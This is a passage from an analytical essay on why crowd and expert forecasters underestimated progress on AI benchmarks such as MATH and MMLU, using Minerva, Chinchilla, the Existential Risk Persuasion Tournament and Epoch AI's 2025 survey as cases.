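The forecast error is still about sixteen times as large for MATH as for video, and nearly four times as large for MMLU, so video's high starting point does not explain the difference. The crowd expected MATH accuracy to move about four times as far as video accuracy, but it moved nine times as far.

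For the video forecast to miss by as much as the MMLU forecast did, the best model would have had to reach about 81%. That was possible, but no model had done it even by 2025. To match the miss on MATH, the best model would have had to reach 95%, which is probably more than the ambiguous labels allow.

The comparison with MMLU is less certain if the accuracy ceiling on SSv2 is low. If the ceiling is 80%, replacing 1 − p with 0.80 − p raises the video miss to 0.43, almost the same as the MMLU miss. But MMLU needs a correction too, because random guessing gets 25% of its questions right. Subtracting 0.25 from p in the numerator raises the MMLU miss to 0.56.

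### New benchmarks and old ones

Researchers had reported results on the two versions of the video dataset since 2017, so forecasters could see how fast accuracy usually rose. The 6.9% record on MATH dated from March 2021, five months before the contest opened. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* recalled that the only results at the time came from two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The commenter argued that, with so few attempts, forecasters should have spread their probabilities more widely and given more than a 5% chance to a score of 80%. The commenter admitted that this was hindsight, but there was a precedent in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

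Forecasts from another tournament suggest that a miss of 2.3 points is normal for an established benchmark. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Five benchmark questions in the underlying data had percentage scores and came due in January 2022, about a year after they closed to forecasts. The forecasts were 1.0 to 4.4 points too low on the four image benchmarks and 0.1 points too high on SQuAD2.0, an established test of answering questions about a text.

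The forecast for SQuAD2.0, a language benchmark, missed by only a small amount, which counts against a simple split between vision and language. Adversarial CIFAR-10 also counts against it, because the record on that vision benchmark fell short of the crowd's forecast by 0.18 in log-odds, while the video record exceeded its forecast. Both vision misses were small, but they went in opposite directions, so progress in vision was not consistently faster or slower than expected.

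This explanation fits MMLU less well than MATH. MMLU was older, and researchers had already tested several language models on it. Its leaderboard includes a score of 53.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is higher than the 49.8% used here as the 2021 record. If that score was eligible and already public in August 2021, the crowd expected a gain of only 3.2 points, not 7.3.

### How Minerva raised the MATH record

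The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained and tested as follows:

1. They started from PaLM, a general language model, in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.
2. They trained it further on technical text, about half of it from scientific preprints and half from web pages with mathematical notation. They took care to keep the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often removed.
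3. For each test problem, they gave the model four solved examples and had it write out a solution step by step.
4. They generated many solutions to the same problem and kept the most common final answer. This is majority voting.

Voting works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Suppose the largest model attempts a problem 64 times and reaches the right answer 22 times. If no wrong answer comes up more than eight times, the right answer wins with only about a third of the votes.

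| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM scored below the crowd's MATH forecast of 12.7%, so size alone would not have surprised forecasters. The smallest Minerva, with about a sixtieth as many parameters, passed the forecast using a single solution per problem. For the largest model, further training on technical text added 24.8 points, and voting among multiple solutions added another 16.7. Forecasters who looked only at how scores rose with model size would have missed most of this improvement.

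### How Chinchilla raised the MMLU record

The MMLU record came from better use of the same amount of computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, because it learned from more than four times as much text.

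The computation needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer must therefore train a larger model on less text. Earlier research had recommended using most of any extra computation to make the model larger. A developer following this advice with ten times the computation would have made the model about 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind concluded from its experiments that both should increase by about 3.2 times, which meant that existing models were too large for the amount of text used to train them.

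Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU (Steinhardt uses 67.5%), compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's score was already higher than the 63.4% that the crowd had forecast for June 2023.

Without Chinchilla, the crowd's forecasts would have been about as accurate for MMLU as for video. In December 2021, Gopher scored 2.9 points above the MMLU forecast for June 2022, and the video model MaskFeat scored 2.0 points above the video forecast. In log-odds, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.10. By the end of June, Chinchilla had raised the MMLU record by another 7.5 points, while the video record had risen by 0.3.

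### Specialised and general models

The video records came from models that researchers had trained on SSv2's own labelled clips. The contest did not allow this for MMLU. Eligible models "must not have been specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset", according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, which repeats Hypermind's rule. The record therefore had to come from general models, and it could rise whenever a company released a better one, even if nobody there had worked on MMLU. Minerva was more specialised, but it too started from a general model that Google had already trained. Video researchers had no comparable supply of ever larger models that they could simply run on the test.

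Several such language models also happened to be released close together. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, lists six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across a broad range of tests. Three of them (Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) appeared between December 2021 and April 2022. Before the contest closed, about one had appeared each year. If releases came at random at that rate, the chance of three or more in the nine months to June 2022 would have been about 5%. The crowd was therefore somewhat unlucky, but companies were also spending more on language models, so a well-informed forecaster might have expected releases to speed up.

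### One day's difference

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the deadline for the MATH question. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high instead of far too low. The video forecast would still have been the closest.

Published results understated what models could do by then. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, and it solved 19.1% of the MATH problems. This was well above the crowd's forecast, but although the model was already available, nobody had published a full result for it.

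The coincidence of timing affected the size of the first MATH miss, but the crowd would have underestimated progress on MATH anyway. By June 2023, when the exact date no longer mattered, the MATH result was 69.6%, 48.6 points above the 2021 crowd's forecast of 21%. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 23.0 points above the forecast. The video forecast for that date was at most 5.7 points off.

### The forecasters' skill

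The same crowd answered all four questions, so a general lack of skill or effort cannot by itself explain why it did better on one than on another. That lack could still have widened the gap, because forecasters who know little about a field and stay close to the current record will do well when the record rises slowly and badly when it jumps.

The next round of forecasts offers a test, because several groups predicted the same two language results. In July 2022, after Minerva and Chinchilla had appeared, the median forecasts for June 2023 were:

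| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

On MATH, all three forecasts were within about six points of the result, which fell inside Hypermind's range. One year of new results had made the benchmark much easier to forecast, which supports the argument about track records. On MMLU, Hypermind's forecast was 13.9 points too low, and the result was again far outside its distribution.

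Part of that error was avoidable. Minerva had scored 75.0% on the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, where Chinchilla had scored 54.9%. Steinhardt calculated that a model as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would beat Chinchilla's overall score by 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year ahead was lower than this, and Steinhardt pointed this out publicly four weeks before Hypermind's forecasts closed. The other two groups had much the same information and came within about five points of the result, so skill or effort did matter on MMLU.

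Some of the best-informed people also did not forecast. One participant later wrote that they skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did.

### Later forecasts of language benchmarks

Forecasters with better credentials than Hypermind's crowd also underestimated language models. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, had 169 participants, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records across many topics. Its AI questions included MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%, even though Minerva reached 50.3% at about that time. The experts' median was 80% in the data Steinhardt reviewed in 2023.

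The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes. Experts had given the MATH outcome 21.4%, and superforecasters 9.3%. For MMLU, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. Both groups were more surprised by an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which they had given probabilities of 8.6% and 2.3%.

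These participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly. Slow change may also have helped the Hypermind crowd on video in 2022.

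By 2025, forecasts of AI benchmarks had become less one-sided. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The other four benchmarks had percentage scores, and the last column is calculated from those.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
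|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |

FrontierMath resembled MATH in 2021, with a low starting score and only a few months of results, yet the median forecast was almost exactly right. Unlike the Hypermind crowd on MATH, many of the forecasters had already seen the first big jump, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecasters also expected fast progress in general, since half of them thought machines would be able to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

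Epoch AI describes most of these forecasts as good or fairly close, but measured in log-odds, three of the four misses in the table are larger than the crowd's 2022 miss on MMLU. On Cybench, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-Bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to keep climbing to about 90%, but progress slowed before that, much as it had on video.
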